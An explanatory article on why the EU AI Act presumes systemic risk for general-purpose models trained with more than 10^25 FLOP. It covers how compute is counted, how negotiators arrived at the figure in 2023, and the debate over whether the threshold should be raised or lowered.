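# Why the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute

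## What the 10^25 FLOP rule says and how training compute is counted

Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider persuades the European Commission (the EU's executive) otherwise. Companies may still train models above this threshold and offer them in Europe, but they must notify the Commission and meet safety obligations that providers of smaller models do not have.

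A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. The 10^25 figure, a one followed by 25 zeros, is the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The most common examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Companies based outside the EU are also providers if they offer their models there.

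### From compute to legal duties

The law's reasoning starts from two definitions in Article 3. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission notes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how it interprets and will enforce the Act, that this definition does not refer to a fixed level of ability and that the bar will move as models improve.

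Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, made on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of experts.

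On the capability route, Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless someone shows that it does not. The number is therefore used in place of a test of what the model can do. The Commission can add benchmarks or change the number by delegated act (a measure amending parts of the law). Until it adopts such an act, the only two things on this route that require a provider to notify the Commission, according to its guidelines, are crossing the compute threshold and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

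Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. According to Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this is workable because developers have to allocate computing resources well before a large training run and so can know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP reports it to two significant figures and describes the method used. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep monitoring its actual compute use.

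Together with the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It can deny that the model has high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results, forecasts from smaller training runs, or details of the architecture and data. Or it can concede the capabilities and deny the risk. In that case, the Commission does not accept that safeguards the provider has built or plans to build exempt a model from the classification, because the duties exist to manage the risk. The burden of proof lies with the provider throughout, and the Commission will consider how far above 10^25 FLOP the model is. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but it can reopen the matter if the facts change or turn out to have been wrong.

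Designation works in the other direction and catches models that the compute count misses. The Commission must consider seven criteria, which Annex XIII, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
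- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

A model is presumed to meet the reach criterion once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The presumption covers only that criterion, so the Commission must still make an overall decision. A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after that decision, and only with new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current.

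Article 55 imposes four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. The documentation and copyright duties for providers of all general-purpose models still apply. A provider that releases its model as open source is normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

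The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the obligations since 2 August 2026. It can order a model's recall and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

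### What goes into the total

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which matters because a modern model goes through several stages of training and often learns from text that other models have written. Under Recital 111, the Act's only elaboration on this point, the total covers computation across all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run on a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is later, smaller-scale training that shapes the model's behaviour or sharpens particular skills. Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model.

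The recital's list is open-ended, so the Commission added a general rule in its guidelines that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in any case all compute that directly updates its parameters. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to find the best ten. If a developer merges the parameters of several models, or starts from an existing model's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters also counts.

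Several large items stay out. Providers need not count:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), which measure a model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, whose benefit reaches the model only through what the researchers learned;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during fine-tuning;
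- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, the technique of teaching a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

The last exclusion most affects how well the count tracks ability. A distilled model can gain much of its parent's skill, but the parent's training compute, which may be many times larger, isn't counted. Such a model could fall well short of 10^25 FLOP and still perform close to the frontier, and the Commission would then have to rely on designation.

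The guidelines also extend the count past deployment. Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of one life cycle, and expects the provider to monitor the total throughout. A model that launches below the threshold can therefore cross it later through further training.

### Two ways to count

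No meter on a training run displays the number of operations, so providers estimate it. The guidelines describe two methods and let providers choose.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. For a standard language model the estimate is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which the model processes text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

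The Commission states this formula in terms of total parameters and limits it to some "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are instead "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, counting only the active parameters reflects the arithmetic actually performed, and the choice of count can decide whether the presumption applies. For example, a hypothetical model could have one trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for each token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 4.5×10^24 operations, under half the threshold, while counting all parameters gives 9×10^25, nine times the threshold. The guidelines' more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, gives the lower figure.

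Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient real case because it is dense and Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Including it raises the estimate by several per cent, to roughly 4×10^25 FLOP, but does not change the model's legal position.

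The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A developer running 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The peak speed assumed here is close to the 989 trillion FLOP per second that the Commission uses in its example for Nvidia's H100 chip. At the same utilisation, 100,000 such chips would take just under three days.

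One method uses token counts and the other uses machine logs, so each can serve as a check on the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two as one possible way to verify what a company declares.

The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, which is looser than the two significant figures suggest. A provider that reports 9×10^24 in good faith might therefore have used as much as 1.17×10^25, which is above the threshold. All operations also count equally whatever their numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, although it requires far fewer hardware resources.

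### The 10^23 criterion and the one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines, not the Act, set two other compute figures that people sometimes confuse with the systemic-risk threshold. The first helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This figure is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and meeting the criterion alone brings only the basic duties on documentation and copyright.

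The Commission derived the number from another passage in the preamble, which describes models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. It looked at eight models of about that size, which had taken between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train. The consultation draft had set the number at 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its earlier examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the law should cover.

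A model still has to be able to do a wide range of tasks well to count as general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, and a model with that wider range qualifies even if its training used less than 10^23 FLOP.

The other figure applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes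 on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Neither figure is binding in the way Article 51 is. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces. The regulation postponed the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is used for, and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the systemic-risk rules in Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII, and its new definitions in Article 3 concern safety components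 and company size. It restates parts of Article 97, on delegated acts, but keeps the Commission's power to amend the threshold. The original threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still in force at the end of 2026.

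## How negotiators arrived at 10^25 and the reasons they gave

The compute threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, but negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP only in December 2023, in the last days of their talks. A draft from the week before had 10^26. Neither version includes a reason for the change.

### Early drafts without a threshold

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as hiring or policing, and placed the main duties on the supplier of the finished system. It mentioned companies that supplied pre-trained models only in a recital, which stated that they should cooperate with the suppliers of finished systems. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of how the rules developed, the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for specific tasks, such as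 classifying images or text.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their approach more than once. A different country chairs the Council every six months. Slovenia, which held the chair in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and France, the next chair, drafted a separate title for it. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones but, as the think tank Open Future noted, left the Commission to define those duties later. Developers could also avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use.

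The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Article 28b of its text covered every "foundation model", the earlier term for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, reach appropriate levels of performance and cybersecurity, and register their models in an EU database. These duties applied to models of any size, so the Parliament did not need a threshold.

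In October 2023, negotiators began to discuss stricter rules for only the largest models, so they needed a way to identify those models. The discussions took place in trilogues, the closed talks in which the Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law. People familiar with the talks said in a report carried by Gulf News that the aim was to deal with the dangers of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. Compute was then just one of the proposed criteria. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the others included the amount of training data, the number of parameters and performance on benchmarks, and the Commission was to work out how to measure them all.

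Google lobbied against the plan. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it warned that in such a young field the thresholds "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk".

### Opposition from France, Germany and Italy

The talks broke down on 10 November, after several large member states turned against the tiers. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models instead, and argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

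Part of the motive was to protect domestic industry. Fortune (2023) reported that France and Germany said the rules would handicap local companies, and it named France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha as start-ups the EU wanted to protect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and took up two ideas from the three countries, model cards (short standard documents describing a model) and codes of practice. Members of the Parliament replied on 24 November that they could accept such codes only as a complement to binding transparency rules for all foundation models.

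### From 10^26 to 10^25

On 28 November, Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent national ambassadors a compromise proposal with two quantitative thresholds, seeking a mandate for the final trilogue on 6 December. The proposal is in the annex to note 16097/23, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

The first threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the figure in the final Act. (The document has "10~26", evidently a misprint.) A model above this threshold would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The second was 10,000 registered business users in the EU, above which a model would be presumed to have a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. Either presumption was enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The EU's earlier Digital Markets Act also uses 10,000 business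 users as one test of whether an online platform is a "gatekeeper", and Kutterer notes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models borrowed elements from that law.

At first, the compute threshold would have covered no known model, because none had reached 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 would almost certainly have met the user threshold, as would any other model that sold well to businesses, however small it was.

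The next text, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, differs on both points and on two others that affect how much the threshold matters:

| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | enough to classify a model | one criterion for designation by decision |
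| Who must evaluate their models | all providers of general-purpose models | only providers of models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission changes the thresholds | implementing act | delegated act |

The business-user threshold therefore stayed in the text but no longer had automatic effect. It became one of the designation criteria now in Annex XIII. The drafters also added "reach" to the definition of systemic risk. They seem to have worked in a hurry, because the new Article A still refers to a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although they had removed the old point b), on reach.

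The change from implementing to delegated acts was probably a concession to the Parliament. Spain had told the other governments that it preferred implementing acts, which give member states more influence, but that it would have to give way in some cases to get a deal.

The negotiators may have chosen the lower number because of a change to the evaluation duty. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its models, so models would be evaluated even though none had reached the compute threshold. The December draft required this only of providers of models with systemic risk. With a threshold of 10^26 and no user test or general duty, the Act would not have automatically required evaluation of any model then in existence, including GPT-4. A threshold of 10^25 avoided this. This is an inference from the two texts, and no negotiator is on record as having made the argument.

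The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions, and agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a 7 December report by the news site Euractiv that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as systemic. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed over the one that France, Germany and Italy wanted. The codes those three countries had wanted instead of binding rules became a way to comply with them.

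Few outsiders understood the threshold well at this point. Agence Europe mistook it for a measure of computing speed, as did a second Fortune (2023) report, which gave it in operations per second.

### The official reasons

The Act's own justification, in Recital 111, explains the choice of compute as a measure but does not mention the figure of 10^25. The legislators reasoned that, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force, cumulative training compute was one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. They called for an "initial threshold" that would be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks.

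The European Commission comes closer in its published questions and answers on general-purpose models, where it explains that the threshold exists to capture "the most advanced models" and that training a model of this size costs tens of millions. But the Commission cites the article numbers of the final Act, so it must have written this after the negotiations. The document is good evidence of how the Commission understands the threshold now, but weaker evidence of what the negotiators had in mind in December 2023.

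The statement closest in time to the decision comes from a Commission press briefing on 11 December 2023, three days after the deal. TechCrunch attended, and Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* summarised its report. According to that summary, officials said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models, but that the talks had not covered whether it applied to any existing model. They left that question to the developers, saying, "We will see what the companies will assess." They also denied writing the rules with particular companies in mind.

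These statements are in tension, because it is hard to choose a number that captures today's leading models without some idea of how much compute they used. The officials may have meant only that the negotiators never went through a list of models together. The officials also had reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute and any claim that the Act covered the model would have rested on outside estimates.

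Such estimates were easy to find. That same month, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers from the non-profit The Future Society, counted the models and companies above 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It described the level of the threshold as "hotly debated", with proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^26.

No known technical study supports choosing 10^25 over nearby values. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had given scientific support on the Act since 2020, but it began studying the technical questions in the chapter on general-purpose models only after the December agreement. In a 2025 study of the threshold for the centre, Erben and colleagues wrote that the EU had "likely" set it to capture models that matched the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. They had input from the AI Office, so they probably would not have written "likely" if a documented rationale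 had been available to them.

### Three explanations

In late 2023 GPT-4 was widely regarded as the most capable model available. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training runs, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the threshold. The Future Society, which used that database, gave the same figure.

At the candidate thresholds, The Future Society counted ten models from private companies above 10^24 FLOP, two above 10^25 and none above 10^26. The two were GPT-4 and, subject to confirmation, a model from the American start-up Inflection. Experts told Fortune that only GPT-4 would meet the 10^25 threshold automatically. The law professor Philipp Hacker said Google's Gemini might also meet it, along with perhaps one or two others.

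If the negotiators wanted a round power of ten that would capture the frontier and little else, 10^25 was the only one that worked. It also fit the legal definition better than the figure it replaced. The November draft, like the Act, tied high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, but it set a higher threshold that those models did not reach.

This explanation is the best supported of the three, and it agrees with what officials said at the briefing. It could be true even if no one calculated how far below GPT-4 to set the threshold. Any such calculation would have been imprecise. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard ways of estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses, and GPT-4's estimated training compute is about twice the threshold.

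The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is stricter than its American counterpart. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order with reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Council's note used the same number four weeks later, which makes it plausible that the Council borrowed it. Kutterer points to another possible source, the prominent July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had already offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off for models that might have dangerous capabilities.

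In either case, borrowing would explain only the November figure, since the final threshold is a tenth of the American one. Neither draft mentions the order. The negotiators may have wanted to be visibly stricter than the United States, but the only evidence for this is the difference between the two numbers, which the GPT-4 explanation already accounts for.

Negotiators may have chosen the threshold to spare European developers. In November, France and Germany wanted to protect their start-ups, and DLA Piper reported that members of the Parliament wanted stricter rules particularly for powerful models from companies outside Europe. The result also suited European companies, since none are on The Future Society's list of providers above 10^24 FLOP, which consists of Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI.

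However, the same list weakens the case. A threshold of 10^24 would also have spared European developers, at least for the moment, and 10^26 would have given them much more room to grow. If the negotiators mainly wanted to protect them, lowering the threshold between November and December worked against that aim. The change to the business-user threshold fits this motive better, because a European start-up with a modest model could have passed 10,000 business customers long before it could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

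Any protection may also have been brief. In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the European and American thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He guessed that Mistral's newly released Mistral Large had probably crossed the European threshold already, though Mistral had not published its training compute, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark associated the European threshold with training runs of around $10 million, while The Future Society put the total investment for a model of that size at €234 million, because it included buying the chips and a year's salaries.

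Negotiators may still have ruled out lower numbers partly to spare European companies. Some could have supported 10^25 because it covered GPT-4 and others because it left out Mistral, without having to agree on a reason.

### Hacker's case for 10^24

Philipp Hacker, professor of law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina, published *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) two days after the deal. Hacker welcomed the duties for models with systemic risk but called the 10^25 threshold "too high" and urged the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act.

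The argument for a lower threshold was that models well behind the frontier were already dangerous enough to need more than transparency rules. Hacker said that GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard already showed systemic risks, and that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would include them. At 10^25, most of the powerful models would have to meet only the minimum standards, which contain nothing on cybersecurity or adversarial testing. The threshold also limits the exemption for open-source models. Hacker considered that limit far too generous and would have prohibited the open release of capable models from about 10^23 FLOP, because users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

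On cost, Hacker relied on The Future Society's calculation that complying with the Parliament's Article 28b would add 1.34% to the investment needed for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.42% for one trained with 10^25. The Future Society had itself called for stricter binding rules from 10^24 FLOP upwards. It made the estimate for a single model and assumed, among other things, that five extra staff would work on evaluation for three months. The estimate is reasonable evidence that a company able to train such a model could afford to comply, but it leaves out the burden on regulators, who would have had about five times as many models to supervise.

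Hacker's underlying disagreement was with how the negotiators defined systemic risk. They had tied it to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and GPT-3.5 was no longer one of them. A threshold of 10^24 would have made sense only if they had defined systemic risk by the harm a model could do, regardless of how it compared with other models.

There is no known reply from the negotiators to this criticism. The Commission held its press briefing the day after the date on Hacker's statement, but Techzine's account of it gives no reason for not setting the threshold lower. The Commission has not since used its power to lower the threshold, and later critics have mostly asked for a higher one.

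## Criticism of the threshold and the Commission's power to change it

Some critics reject training compute as a measure of risk, whatever the threshold. Others accept the measure but think 10^25 FLOP, a figure from 2023, now covers too many models. The Commission can change the number itself but has not done so.

### Whether training compute measures risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like the EU's would probably fail to reduce risk. She held that researchers cannot predict which abilities will emerge at which scale, though a regulator who picks a number assumes they can.

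One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, released in September 2023. Much smaller models soon outperformed it, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, released seven months later. By the architecture-based formula, Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7×10^23, less than a fifth as much.

The study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre partly supports Hooker. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts how well a model guesses the next token, is less good at predicting its average score across many tasks, and does not reliably predict its performance on any single task. This is a problem for a rule about systemic risk, because the worst harms would come more from particular skills, such as hacking, than from a high average score.

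Models can also improve with little or no additional training compute. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Both methods use more compute per answer but add nothing to the training total. OpenAI's o1, released two months after Hooker's essay, was the first prominent model built around long reasoning. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as using up to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Even at five times, a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25.

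Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) put the objection in more legal terms in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. They argue that a threshold based on a single quantity departs from the principle that regulation should not favour one technical design over another. They also doubt that training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of risk. They expect it to become a worse sign as developers make more use of distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models, and they advise the AI Office to reconsider the role of training compute. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a commercial interest in how the EU classifies models, were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content.

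The usual example of a capable model that the threshold misses is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6×10^25. The hardware figures are consistent with the lower number. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Performing 3.3×10^24 FLOP in that time would take about 33% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which is a plausible rate of utilisation.

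A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. In the company's published tests, R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went into post-training, which would make the total around 4×10^24 FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) noted that the research group Epoch AI estimates o1 to be above the threshold. On these estimates, the presumption covers o1 but not R1, despite their similar performance.

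*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concedes that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but defends it as more practical than the alternatives. A developer can calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training a model, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities or count its users. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a threshold spares small developers.

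They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter". A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and examine the model's risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They consider the AI Act largely consistent with this and criticize Hooker for lacking nuance about the purpose of thresholds and for describing the existing rules inaccurately.

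Treating the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, because the provider of such a model has to do some testing and can contest the classification. It is a weaker answer to DeepSeek, because a first filter does nothing about a model it lets through. Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily evade the threshold, since less compute generally means a less capable model. But their claim assumes a given architecture and training algorithm, and DeepSeek's advantage came from improving both. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to its compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Within months, R1's post-training exceeded that 14%. The Act counts cumulative training compute, so it handles this case better than their proposal.

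The Act relies on designation to cover, legally, the models that the threshold misses. In practice, someone has to notice such a model, and the Commission has to gather evidence and judge it, which takes far more work than comparing a number with a threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They propose this as a check on false declarations, but it could also help find candidates for designation, because it would pick out models that are simply efficient.

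### Whether 10^25 is out of date

Clark predicted in 2024 that the threshold would catch far more companies than the EU expected, based on the cost of training. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, rented at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $7 million, or $10.4 million after adding 50% for bugs and failures. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $104 million with the same allowance. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

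The number of models above the threshold has grown as Clark expected. The Future Society counted two in December 2023. By February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Mistral's Large 2 was also above it. Mistral is one of the European start-ups that France had wanted to protect. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold.

More recent counts are less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a second-hand figure of more than 30 models for May 2026, which it described as more than double the earlier number. Epoch AI's count had already passed 30 a year before, so the true total in 2026 was probably well above that. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

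*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). Even 103 models is several times the number that a small regulator could examine closely. By contrast, the paper finds that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

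Erben and colleagues similarly recommended using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would also catch earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. (Heim also co-authored this study, so it is not an independent endorsement of compute thresholds.) They suggested reviewing the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability and evidence on algorithmic efficiency twice a year. They also described the option of tying the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

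The threshold would need frequent review if training compute kept growing at its past rate. According to the study, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the compute used for frontier models would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, offsetting a tenfold increase in the threshold.

The study also explains why the threshold might have to fall. As methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. A regulator who wanted to cover every model with the hacking ability of a 2025 system, for example, would have to keep lowering it. The main argument for raising the threshold is that a regulator with limited staff can examine only so many models properly. Society may also learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous,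 so that older models need less attention.

The choice between these arguments depends on the threshold's purpose, which Erben and colleagues list as an open question. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This favours a threshold that changes with those models and rises if they use more compute. Hacker, by contrast, proposed 10^24 on the assumption that a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear.

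The staffing argument for raising the threshold is strong. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to take effect, or roughly one person for each model above the threshold that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. Raising the threshold would reduce the unit's workload, but the Commission could also hire more people, or examine the leading models closely and rely on providers' own reports for the rest.

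Evidence from December 2026 counts against simply raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. The models below that level include some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms.

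If the EU had already adopted the study's figure, the presumption would have missed some of the most capable models, which are the ones the Act's definition describes. Their providers would not have had to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, and the Commission would have had to designate the models one by one. The disclosure also casts doubt on outside counts of models above 10^26, since these depend on the kind of estimate that McCandlish called too high. However, the Commission's method includes synthetic data that is not public, so it could produce higher totals than Anthropic's.

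In the American debate, Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models and would burden small developers. The gap is less than tenfold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Sacks's point about small developers is stronger, since many companies could already afford a 10^25 FLOP run in 2024. Anthropic's proposal tries to address this by combining the compute figure with a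 test of the developer's size, but the EU's presumption has no such test.

### How the Commission can change the number

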